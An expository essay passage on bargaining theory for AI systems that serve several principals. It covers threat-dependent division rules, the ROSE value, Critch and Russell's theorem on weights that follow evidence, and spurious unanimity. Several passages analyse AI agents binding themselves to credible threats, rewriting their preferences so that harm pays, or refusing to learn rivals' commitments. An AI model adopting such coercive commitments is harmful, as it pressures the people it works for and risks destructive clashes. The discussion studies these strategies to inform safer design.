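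Suppose Mira, Tom and Priya each earn $100 from a shared system, and Mira, as its administrator, can shut it down and leave everyone with nothing. Against the other two, she would shut it down, because otherwise they would have $200 to her $100. Her threat power, which is her side's earnings minus the other side's, is then $0 instead of −$100. With one ally it is $100, because the two of them earn $200 and the third person earns $100. With all three together it is $300. Mira's share is the average of these three amounts, about $133, which leaves about $83 each for Tom and Priya. If Tom were the only other user, the power to shut the system down would gain Mira nothing, because she would lose as much as he did.

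The total value of the power grows with the number of people who depend on the system. An earlier version of the paper, Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), considers a regulator whose approval a large number of people need. The regulator's position is worth about 25% of everything those people produce. With two regulators, the positions are together worth about 42% if both must approve and about 8.5% if approval from either is enough. If a regulator who blocks the work is penalized a fraction *c* of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − *c*)², so a penalty of half the lost output removes three quarters of the value.

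A person with no power to act may still have to pay those who can. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two people must choose the same plan for anyone to benefit. If both choose the better plan, they and a passive third person earn $200 each, and if both choose the worse one, all three earn $100 each. The rule gives the two active people $222 each and the passive one $156. Without the third person, the other two would get $200 each, so they gain from the presence of someone who would lose if they failed to coordinate.

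Harsanyi's solution also applies when people cannot pay each other. It is an efficient outcome with welfare weights chosen so that, if the weighted utilities were money, the threat formula would give everyone exactly what they already get in that outcome. Nobody would then need to make a payment. For a pure bargaining problem, this is the Nash solution. For more than two people, there may be several such outcomes.

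Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, instead treat what groups could obtain as a constraint on the outcome, and maximise the product of gains over individual disagreement payoffs subject to it. Suppose three people can earn $120 together, Mira and Tom could earn $70 without Priya, and no other group can earn anything. An equal split gives Mira and Tom $80 between them, more than they could earn without Priya, so the constraint has no effect. Harsanyi's formula gives them about $52 each and Priya only $17. The difference resembles the earlier choice between using Mira's workstation as the baseline for measuring gains and using it only to set a minimum.

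### Paying people to invent harms

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor objects in the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that such rules encourage everyone to look for new ways to hurt the others. With two players, if one can do something at no cost that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, having that option is worth $500 to the first player, even if they never use it.

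As with the unused workstations, each side does better by investing in a threat, whatever the other does. Suppose a shared AI divided the $100 by the CoCo value, and finding material for a damaging complaint cost $15. If only Mira looked for material, she would end up with $60 and Tom with $25. If both did, their threats would cancel out, and each would end up with $35 instead of the $50 they would each get if neither looked. Unlike spare machines, these threats also make a breakdown more dangerous, because two complaints would cost Mira and Tom $70 each.

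Diffractor looks for the source of the problem in Kalai and Kalai's five axioms, which together single out the CoCo value. The outcome must maximise the total payoff; a player who earns more than the other in every case must end up with more; adding a constant to one player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's value; adding a strategy that merely mixes old ones must change nothing; and a player must never lose by gaining a strategy. Diffractor rejects the last axiom, called monotonicity in strategies.

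Suppose Mira has only one strategy, the one that does best in the contest over differences. Whatever Tom does, she will end up at least *d* ahead of him. Since their total cannot exceed *s*, he can get at most ½*s* − ½*d*, and would accept the CoCo value if offered it. By the monotonicity axiom, giving Mira her other strategies back cannot lower her payoff, so she must still get at least her CoCo payoff. The same reasoning applies to Tom, and because the two payoffs add up to *s*, neither can get more.

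According to Diffractor, it is a mistake to treat a person who chooses to do harm like one who cannot avoid it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If somebody then installs one, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option has made you worse off. Similarly, Tom might give up a lot to escape a harm that Mira could not help causing, but that doesn't give him a reason to do so when she could refrain.

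Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom from an arbiter's point of view. An arbiter should reward people for revealing their options, or at least not punish them, because revealed options increase the total that everyone can achieve. This is a good reason to protect someone who reveals a useful option, but a much weaker one when the option, like Mira's complaint, could never increase the total.

### Fallbacks that nobody would want to change

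Diffractor's first alternative requires each party's fallback to be its best response to the other's if talks fail. The parties still maximise the total and split the gain equally. Mira would not spend $10 to hurt Tom after a breakdown, so the complaint can't be her fallback and the split returns to 50–50. The server's owner would leave it on, so Mira gets $100 and Tom $500. Nothing changes for the hot-dog vendors, because each would still go to the beach if talks failed.

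The condition is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each party and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. A traffic light is an example. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two is also a correlated equilibrium. But a game often has many of them.

Suppose Mira's and Tom's separate agents can each use half of a network link or all of it. If both use half, each earns $50. If one takes all of it while the other asks for half, they earn $60 and $20. If both try to take all of it, the link fails and each loses $100. In one equilibrium, Mira's agent takes the whole link and Tom's asks for half. With this as the fallback, splitting the extra $20 from sharing equally gives her $70 and him $30. In the opposite equilibrium, their payoffs are reversed. A coin toss between the two would give a fallback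 of $40 each and a final split of 50–50, but requiring the fallback to be an equilibrium is no reason to choose the coin toss over either of the others. The CoCo value gives a single answer of 50–50, but it uses the failed link as the fallback.

With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a group's fallback should be. Diffractor notes that one could model the people outside the group as a single opponent or as individuals who each act alone, and that these assumptions can give different results. Other readers of the post suggested using whatever actually happens when talks fail. That would keep the fallback realistic, but when talks succeed, no one observes what would have happened if they had failed.

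### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed ROSE (random-order surplus extraction), a rule that averages over which party has the initiative. The party with the initiative, the leader, commits to an action first and assumes that the other party, the follower, will respond by maximising its own payoff. The leader then pays the follower just enough to choose the response that is best for the two of them together. The leader's payoff after this payment is the amount it can extract. The follower then proposes that both carry out the plan with the largest total payoff, with the leader getting exactly that amount and the follower keeping the rest.

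In the hot-dog example, if the efficient vendor leads, it goes to the beach. The other vendor could earn $100 by joining it but only $80 at the airport, so the leader pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If the less efficient vendor leads, it commits to the beach. The efficient vendor could earn $300 by joining it but only $240 at the airport, so the leader would have to pay $60 to have the beach to itself, which would leave it with $140. The efficient vendor then offers to guarantee the leader that $140 if they swap places, and keeps $540 of the $680 total. Averaged over the two orders, the efficient vendor gets $560 and the other gets $120. In general, a player's ROSE value is half the largest total plus half the difference between what that player can extract when leading and what the other player can extract when leading.

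A simple threat doesn't increase what a leader can extract. If Mira destroys $60 of Tom's money whatever he does, she lowers both the total and the amount he would get without her payment by $60. These effects cancel out, so she gains nothing and loses whatever the destruction costs her. In the data-set example, whoever leads can hold out for the full $100, so the average is 50–50 with or without the complaint.

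Conditional threats work differently. Suppose Mira writes a script that shuts the server down only if Tom picks his favourite plan. When she leads, his best response is now the other plan, which gives her $200 instead of $100. When he leads, she still gets $100, so her ROSE value rises from 100 to 150. Making the shutdown more painful for Tom would not raise it further. The threatener's gain therefore depends on what she can obtain, not on how much harm she threatens. Conditional threats also create a problem when the fallback is an equilibrium, because they can add a second one. Once the script is running, Tom does best to avoid his favourite plan, and Mira loses nothing by leaving the script in place, so 200 for Mira and 400 for Tom becomes an equilibrium alongside 100 for Mira and 500 for Tom.

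The table gives both parties' payoffs in dollars under the three rules, with Mira or the efficient vendor first.

| Situation | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set, with Mira's complaint | 75, 25 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Hot-dog vendors | 440, 240 | 440, 240 | 560, 120 |
| Server that Mira can shut down | 300, 300 | 100, 500 | 100, 500 |
| The same, with a costly shutdown | 250, 350 | 100, 500 | 100, 500 |
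| The same, with a free shutdown and the script | 300, 300 | Between 100, 500 and 200, 400 | 150, 450 |
| Network link | 50, 50 | Between 30, 70 and 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

It isn't obvious that a rule should ignore every conditional threat. A homeowner who promises to resist burglars is making one, and a rule that disregarded the promise would favour the burglar. Ignoring threats can also deprive people of a fair reward. Suppose a baker has a loaf that a customer values at $3, and can only hand it over or throw it away. Throwing it away gains the baker nothing, so the ROSE value treats that option as an empty threat and gives the customer the whole $3, whereas the CoCo value would give each of them $1.50. The baker could avoid the problem by agreeing on a price before buying the flour, but someone who has already done the work has little bargaining power.

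When people cannot pay each other, Diffractor uses welfare weights in the same way as Harsanyi. This gives Mira 0.556 of the night, and her threat to delete the library has no effect. Her workstation, which could do 30% of a night's work, would still raise her share to 0.689, because it limits what Tom can demand when he leads. Every ROSE outcome in a bargaining problem is at least as good for both people as tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. But some problems have several ROSE outcomes, and Diffractor has not proved that one always exists when payments are impossible. There is also no set of simple axioms yet that leads to ROSE in general, as there is for the CoCo value.

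### AI systems that can bind themselves

Both of Diffractor's alternatives exclude simple threats that a party would regret carrying out. One commenter on Diffractor's post replied that an agent can choose its entire policy in advance. A policy of carrying out threats may produce the best results overall if it leads others to give way, even though following it after a breakdown would leave the agent worse off. Threats from an agent that sticks to such a policy are credible. The commenter also noted that a party could get around equilibrium fallbacks by changing its preferences before the talks so that it would want to carry out the harm. If Mira handed her decisions to an agent that valued a complaint against Tom at more than $10, the complaint would become that agent's best response, and the split would move back towards 75–25.

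People find it hard to bind themselves like this, but AI systems may find it easier. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that can make credible commitments before they bargain. Each eventually adopts a program that determines its demands and what it will do if the talks fail, and this program can depend on the other agent's program. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Interpretability tools, which let outsiders examine a model's internal workings, could help one agent verify another's commitment.

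Unlike Nash's model, DiGiovanni's does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. They can make commitments at different times and in stages, and each may be wrong about what the other has done. Rational parties never carry out their threats in Nash's game, but in DiGiovanni's model they might. For example, Mira's agent might commit to demanding $75 while Tom's commits to refusing anything below $50. Because these demands are incompatible, Mira's agent would file the complaint, and Mira would lose $10 and Tom $60. An agent might even choose not to learn about the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. If both do this, a clash becomes more likely.

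The model is purely theoretical. It assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, and it leaves out reputation and human developers' choices. Even so, it gives designers reason not to rely on threats remaining hypothetical. DiGiovanni lists several partial commitments that an AI could make before it settles on a complete program. One is to put strong norms of impartiality in bargaining into an auditable model specification, the document that describes how an AI is meant to behave. Another is to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless stand-in for what a principal cares about. Carrying out a threat against the stand-in does less damage.

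An AI that serves both Mira and Tom has an advantage over two separate agents because its designers can decide in advance which fallbacks count. They could choose a non-hostile fallback and announce it before anyone invests in threats. They could also forbid the AI to harm one principal on another's instructions, which would prevent Mira from using it to delete the library or run her shutdown script. The regulator examples also suggest that no single principal's veto should stop the whole system, and that anyone who does block it should bear part of the damage.

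None of this controls what principals do with other AI systems. If Mira's own agent has already committed to file the complaint unless she gets $75, a shared AI that insists on 50–50 leaves her with $40 and Tom with a loss of $10. Tom would have been better off with the $25 she offered. Giving in would protect him this time but would make such commitments profitable. The shared AI could compromise by refusing only some of the time. A policy of refusal works best if Mira knows about it before she sets up her agent and can verify that the shared AI will keep to it.

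## Pareto-optimal policies when principals hold different beliefs

Mira and Tom have so far disagreed about what the AI should do, but not about what is likely to happen. Critch and Russell use a cake to show what changes when principals also hold different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon receive a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

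If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. This policy is in effect a bet on the colour, and both prefer it ex ante, meaning in advance and by their own beliefs.

The bet also gives the robot a reason to check the cake's colour, even though neither owner cares about it. Alice and Bob would both accept the bet even if inspecting the cake lowered each one's expected utility by 6, because 21 is still better than 20.

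A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to him scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the colour, the robot gives Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if *r* is below 1/3, and splits the cake in between. At 2/3, splitting ties with giving Alice everything. The robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Bob would still get at most 20. Alice likewise gets at most 20 when *r* is 1/3, so every fixed weight leaves at least one of them with less than 27.

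### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell proved a theorem about what the AI must do instead. Each principal has a starting weight and a prior, which is the set of probabilities the principal assigns before the AI has observed anything. Write *w*ᴀ for Alice's starting weight and *P*ᴀ for the probability that her prior gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given the actions it took. Write *E*ᴀ for the utility she would now expect from an action, judged by her own beliefs after the same observations. With the same notation for Bob, the AI always chooses the action that maximises

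*w*ᴀ*P*ᴀ*E*ᴀ + *w*ʙ*P*ʙ*E*ʙ.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice's share of the total weight is then 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. A green cake has the opposite effect, so Bob gets the whole cake, and the robot carries out the bet. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so their ratio would never change. This gives the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

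The formula also requires the AI to judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs. Averaging the beliefs instead can be worse for everyone. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines two AIs that find a locked safe and must pay $1 for each combination they try. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Acting alone, each would try its own guess, which it values at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI with the average of their beliefs would give each guess a probability of only 0.45 and value it at 1.35, so it would try neither. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

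### Why the theorem holds

The proof begins with the familiar fact that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. This holds even when Alice and Bob use different probabilities, because lotteries between policies still make the feasible set convex.

In this step a policy is a complete plan for both colours, and the weights are fixed. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and always splitting the cake scores 20, so an AI that chose its whole plan in advance would choose the bet. Fixed weights fail only if the AI looks at the cake and then chooses again with the same weights.

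The next step introduces an imaginary coin that lands on Alice's side with probability *w*ᴀ and on Bob's side with probability *w*ʙ = 1 − *w*ᴀ. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and the AI's payoff is her utility. If it lands on Bob's side, the world works as he believes and the payoff is his utility. The AI never sees the coin, so its expected payoff from any policy is *w*ᴀ times what Alice expects plus *w*ʙ times what Bob expects, which is the sum from the previous step. Serving two principals therefore becomes an ordinary decision problem for one agent that is unsure which world it is in.

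By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side, given some observations, is proportional to *w*ᴀ*P*ᴀ. The formula selects the action with the highest expected payoff under these updated probabilities. A red cake is nine times as likely in Alice's world as in Bob's, so the AI becomes 90% confident that it is in hers and gives her the cake.

The coin is only a device for the proof, and a red cake does not make Alice's wishes more important than Bob's. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, remarks that a person whose decisions followed this pattern might feel that they were finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

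Critch and Russell state the theorem as an "if and only if", but one direction can fail when a starting weight is zero. Suppose Bob's weight is 0 and Alice is certain that the cake will be red. If it turns out green, both terms in the formula are zero, so the robot may throw the cake away. Giving it to Bob instead would be better for him and, according to Alice's initial beliefs, no worse for her. The wasteful policy therefore satisfies the formula but isn't Pareto-optimal. Treutlein points out that this can't happen when everyone's weight is positive. If some weights are zero, the formula guarantees only that no other policy is better for everybody.

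### Milder disagreements

Now suppose that Alice gives red a probability of 60% and Bob gives it 40%. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.60 and 0.40. Alice's weight is still below 2/3, so the robot splits the cake. Each of them would expect only 0.6 × 30 = 18 from a bet, which is less than the 20 they get from half a cake. Because half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, betting the whole cake appeals only to someone who is more than two thirds sure of winning.

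Suppose instead that the robot sees two cakes before it divides one of them, and that both principals consider the colours independent. If both cakes are red, the weights are proportional to 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16. Alice's share of the total weight is now 0.69, which is above the threshold, so she gets the whole cake. Bob gets it if both are green, and they split it if the colours differ. Each expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than from always splitting. The probabilities can be squared only because the principals consider the colours independent. Two photographs of the same red cake would leave the weights at 0.60 and 0.40, because both principals would expect the second photograph to match the first.

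Small differences in belief can have large effects over time. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. If 60 of the first 100 cakes are red, the ratio reaches about 3,300 to 1. If 55 are red, the ratio still reaches about 58 to 1, because Alice's belief was closer than Bob's, though neither was exactly right.

Alice and Bob can both accept this because each expects to gain from it. After one cake, Alice's weight will be either 0.6 or 0.4, and by her own probabilities it averages 0.52. Bob's weight also averages 0.52 by his own probabilities, so the shares of control they expect add up to 104%.

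### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem doesn't specify the starting weights, and Critch calls Pareto optimality "not an adequate solution concept on its own". The table shows what the robot does with different starting weights in the original case, where each principal is 90% sure. At the boundaries, the policies on either side are equally good.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
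|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

A bargaining solution can choose among these policies. If neither gets any cake without an agreement, the disagreement point is (0, 0). No policy gives the two of them a total above 54, so the product of their gains is at most 27 × 27. The bet reaches this maximum, so it is the Nash solution. It is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it gives each of them 90% of their largest possible gain of 30. Any starting weight for Alice between 0.18 and 0.82 leads to this policy, so they don't need to agree on an exact number.

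The two rules can give different solutions when the fallbacks differ. Suppose Alice could buy herself half a cake if the talks failed, making the disagreement point (20, 0). The Nash solution is still the bet, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about 28.0 for Alice and 22.7 for Bob. This point lies between two rows of the table, and the AI can reach it by following the bet with probability 0.52 and the next policy down with probability 0.48. Alice's starting weight would have to be 0.82, but both policies and every lottery between them tie at that weight, so the agreement must also specify the lottery. Critch suggests slightly altering the utility functions to remove the flat parts of the frontier, so that different points have different weights.

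Bets can also make an agreement possible. Suppose that without an agreement Alice and Bob would scramble for the cake, and each is 80% sure of winning it, so each values this fallback at 24. Both would reject an even split, worth 20, but accept the bet, worth 27. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan in December 2020, Critch gave this kind of case as the reason for wanting Pareto-optimal policies at all. A plan that wastes possible gains is more likely to be worth less to someone than their fallback, and Critch fears that companies or states would then build competing AI systems.

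Once bets are possible, principals may need to bargain over the weights again. Suppose Mira thinks there is a 60% chance that a software update will arrive by evening and Tom thinks there is a 40% chance, although the update affects neither person's jobs. Without a bet, the Nash solution gave Mira two thirds of the night and made Tom's weight 1.155 times hers. If the AI starts from those weights and adjusts them to the evidence, Mira gets 85% of the night if the update arrives and 25% if it doesn't. This policy is Pareto-optimal, but she expects 0.611 from it, less than the 0.667 she had without the bet.

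Applying the Nash solution to the enlarged feasible set reduces the ratio of Tom's starting weight to Mira's to 1.07. Mira then gets 87% or 36% of the night, and her expected utility stays at 0.667. Tom's rises from 0.577 to 0.624, so he gets the entire benefit of the bet. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the benefit, raising each person's expected utility from 0.618 to 0.644.

### An agent on a frozen lake

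Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. (They define Pareto optimality in the weaker sense, so zero weights cause no difficulty.) The agent moved across a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal, the optimist, wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other, the sceptic, wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square other than the intended one.

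In one run, every move succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2, as the sceptic wanted. Each successful move had a probability of 1 under the optimist's beliefs and 0.8 under the sceptic's, so it multiplied the ratio of the optimist's weight to the sceptic's by 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1.

In the other run, moves could slip, and the first move did. The optimist had assigned zero probability to slips, so the optimist's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

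Desai and colleagues also estimated how the loser would view the agent's progress. At each point in a run, they simulated 100 continuations in a world that worked as the losing principal believed. The sceptic expected a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the agent turned, when the sceptic's expected reward fell sharply. The optimist lost hope after the first slip. The researchers warn that losing principals may be tempted to end the cooperation. Their experiment confirmed that the agent settles bets as the theorem predicts, but it had no human participants, so it couldn't measure how often losers would quit.

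The optimist lost everything at once because they were certain. A principal who gives the other's view some probability has some protection. Suppose Bob gives a 10% probability to Alice's whole account of how the bakery chooses its colours. Then his probability for any sequence of cakes is at least a tenth of hers. If they start with equal weights, his weight can never fall below 1/11, or about 9%.

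### When the loser wants to leave

Critch and Russell say that contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals still uphold them after the bets are settled. In the cake example, Bob has a motive to leave if the cake turns out to be red, because the policy then gives him nothing and any fallback worth more than nothing is better for him.

If Bob can leave at that point, the agreement has to account for it. Suppose either of them can call off the deal after seeing the cake, in which case each gets 10. The robot can keep the loser in the deal by tossing a coin to decide whether to give the winner the whole cake or split it evenly. The winner then expects 25 and the loser 10. Before seeing the cake, each of them expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is better than an even split but worse than the full bet. This works only if the loser can't leave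 after the coin toss.

An AI that serves the same principals for years settles such bets continually. Critch told Filan that a principal with very inaccurate beliefs would lose influence with every observation, so Critch doesn't recommend the theorem as a way to run a shared AI. The prospect of winning persuades people to join the agreement, but the result can be very unfair to those who were misinformed. Critch knows of no rule that balances cooperation and fairness correctly.

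The forum post *Complete Class* derives a version of the theorem from results in statistical decision theory and compares it with futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal for a government in which people vote on goals and bet money on how to achieve them. Someone who bets badly under futarchy becomes poorer but keeps an equal vote, whereas under Critch's rule people bet their votes. The post calls this harsh but suggests that the results might be milder in practice, because people wouldn't bet everything they had and the winners would still want to look after the losers.

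The winners' concern for the losers could help, because the AI would count it as part of the winners' utility functions. Economists who study markets have found that caution about betting is weaker protection over a long period.

### The same rule in markets

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes traders who divide a fixed supply of goods in every period and disagree about the probabilities of future events. In a Pareto-optimal division, the product of four quantities is the same for every trader: the trader's marginal utility, welfare weight, discount for time, and the probability the trader had given to the events so far. This is the rule Critch and Russell derived for AI systems, applied to consumption.

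In one example, where traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, competitive trading changes their shares of total wealth exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of their theories. The traders settle their bets by buying and selling assets, so they don't need a planner. If one trader has correct beliefs and the others don't, that trader's share approaches 100%.

These traders never bet everything, because their marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If all are equally patient, those with less accurate beliefs still lose almost everything in the long run, regardless of the shape of their utility functions. But the traders in this model never learn from experience, so it doesn't cover someone like the open-minded Bob.

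A patient trader with wrong beliefs can outlast an impatient one with correct beliefs. Suppose an event has a 60% chance in each period. One trader knows this but has a discount factor of 0.90, meaning they value each period 0.90 times as much as the one before. Another wrongly believes the chance is 40% but has a discount factor of 0.99. By Blume and Easley's formula, the trader with correct beliefs disappears. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extends the analysis to Pareto-optimal allocations more generally, and finds that beliefs and discount factors alone determine who survives. If an AI's principals differ in patience, the more accurate one may therefore not end up with the most.

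Critch told Filan in 2020 that a few researchers had shown interest in the theorem, but that no group had pursued it. Since then, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* has reached a similar conclusion about principals who differ in patience, which is that an AI serving them needs rewards that depend on past events as well as on the current state.

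In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato instead weakens the Pareto principle, applying it only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn more. The weaker principle still implies that a planner must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. But it doesn't require the planner to settle the cake bet, because the loser stops preferring the bet as soon as the colour is known. Whether bets like this one should count as improvements is a separate dispute.

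### What the theorem assumes

Critch and Russell assume that the AI remembers everything it has observed, can randomise, and works for a fixed number of steps. They also assume that it knows each principal's prior and utility function. In practice it would have to learn them, and principals might misreport them. Finally, they assume that the principals do nothing after creating the AI, although real principals would keep acting in the same world and might interfere with the AI.

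The theorem also assumes that each principal is a perfect Bayesian, who changes beliefs only in response to new observations. But people often change their minds by thinking longer about what they already know. If Bob realises that he made a mistake in his reasoning about bakeries, the theorem gives the AI no way to correct his starting probabilities or restore the weight he has lost. Critch told Filan that this was a major shortcoming.

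The most demanding assumption is that the principals have common knowledge of their disagreement. Alice knows what Bob believes, he knows that she knows, and so on, and neither wants to revise their beliefs any further. Robert Aumann proved that two people with a common prior can't disagree under these conditions, so Alice and Bob must have started from different priors.

If the principals did share a prior, talking could bring them close to agreement fairly quickly. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about two agents who want their estimates to differ by at most *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The number of messages they need is at most proportional to 1/(*δε*²), no matter how many possible states the world has. But the paper considers a common prior a very strong assumption for people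 and AI systems. According to the forum post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, AI agents that work for different principals can't be expected to share priors, or even to know each other's, without coordination. The post adds that an agent with limited computing power may have many reasonable priors, so the principals could perhaps agree on one in advance. If they all adopted it as their own, they would have no differences in belief to bet on.

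Critch doubts that people often reach common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people might argue about privacy from AI systems until they seem to disagree only about whether a lack of privacy would cause distress. They may still mean different things by "distress", and in Critch's experience a longer conversation always uncovers some confusion or difference in information.

A difference in information undermines the case for betting. Suppose Bob has visited the bakery and Alice hasn't. His confidence in green is evidence she should consider before agreeing to the bet. She might do better to ask him what he saw, and Critch suggests she could offer him a larger starting weight in return. The theorem doesn't include a procedure for this trade. An AI that applied the theorem before Bob shared what he saw would give him the cake because of information he could have told Alice.

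## Whether agreement based on conflicting beliefs should count

Alice and Bob both prefer betting the cake on its colour to splitting it evenly. Under the ordinary Pareto principle, their agreement is enough to make the bet the better policy. Many economists think the principle is mistaken in this case, because Alice and Bob agree only while at least one of them misjudges the chances.

### One belief and one utility function

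Part of the case against the principle comes from a theorem about groups that try to act like a single rational person. Suppose the robot must have one probability for a red cake and one utility function that it applies whatever the colour turns out to be, and must also respect every ex ante agreement between its owners. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, proved that a group whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes can meet both requirements only by following a single member.

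To see why, suppose the robot can also do small favours that matter to only one owner. Alice would accept a bet that gains her 1 unit of utility if the cake is red and costs her 8 if it is green, because she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. Bob doesn't care, so the Pareto principle requires the robot to accept too. If the robot gives Alice any weight, it will accept the bet only if its own probability of red is at least 8/9. If the possible loss were 10, Alice would refuse, so the robot's probability must be at most 10/11. Bets with losses closer to 9 narrow that probability to exactly 90%. By the same reasoning, bets that matter only to Bob require exactly 10%. The robot can't hold both probabilities, so it must give one owner no weight.

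In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) explains that the result depends on which version of the Pareto principle is used. The weak version applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option, and it leads to some form of dictatorship. The strong version also applies when one person gains and the others are indifferent. This rules out ignoring anybody, so no rule meets all the requirements.

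Critch and Russell's policy, whose weights depend on the evidence, keeps the Pareto principle but gives up the single utility function. With equal starting weights, the robot behaves as if the cake had a 50% chance of being red, and as if Alice's utility counted nine times as much as Bob's when the cake is red and a ninth as much when it is green. The robot's ranking of outcomes therefore depends on the colour, although neither owner's does.

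According to Mongin, most writers would rather drop the Pareto principle, because they regard the other requirement as part of rationality. But he adds that someone still has to show why a standard for individuals should also apply to whoever decides for them. A robot that chooses its whole plan in advance and keeps to it is carrying out a contract, which isn't obviously irrational. So the theorem doesn't give Alice and Bob themselves a reason to reject the bet.

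### A duel that both men want

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to duel at dawn, although either can back out. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure of winning, each expects a payoff of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both want to fight.

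Each man would refuse the duel if he were less than five sixths sure of winning. One man's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so they could not both want the duel if they agreed on the odds. They disagree about who should win, and they agree to duel only because they also disagree about who will. Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for a shared preference that people hold for conflicting reasons. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, but not that society must stop it.

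The cake bet has the same structure. If Alice and Bob shared a probability *p* of red, she would expect 30*p* from the bet and he would expect 30(1 − *p*). These always add up to 30, while the even split gives them a combined 40. Alice expects to gain from the bet only if *p* is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no shared probability makes both expect to gain. Adding their utilities requires a common scale, but finding the two thresholds does not, so this objection also applies when we cannot compare their utilities.

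Mongin argues more generally that anyone who decides for a group should have reasons for the decision, and that these must come from whatever led the members to their preferences, since preferences are not reasons in themselves. If those underlying considerations conflict, the decision-maker has no reason to follow the agreement, and no reason to do the opposite.

In Mongin's example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect an influx of the neighbour's products and people to replace a way of life they consider backward. The others want a little convenience and expect to keep the traditions they value, because they think the country is too small to attract such an influx. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't pay for the bridge just because everyone wants it.

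Mongin also applies the argument when nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will bring convenience and destroy the old way of life. One group may accept the convenience to get the destruction, while the other does the reverse. Mongin considers this agreement spurious too, but that goes too far for a shared AI. When Mira and Tom settled two yes-or-no decisions together, each accepted a loss on one to win the other, and each really got 19 instead of 10. If agreements like this didn't count, few bargains would. The objection is stronger when limited to conflicting beliefs, since at least one person's hopes will prove wrong once the cake's colour is known.

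### What the weaker principles permit

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's own proposal is cautious. Under their restricted Pareto condition, unanimity counts only between options for which everybody assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. A coin toss for the cake qualifies, but a bet on its colour doesn't. They proved that a group with one belief and one utility function meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs. (Some weights may be negative unless further conditions exclude this.)

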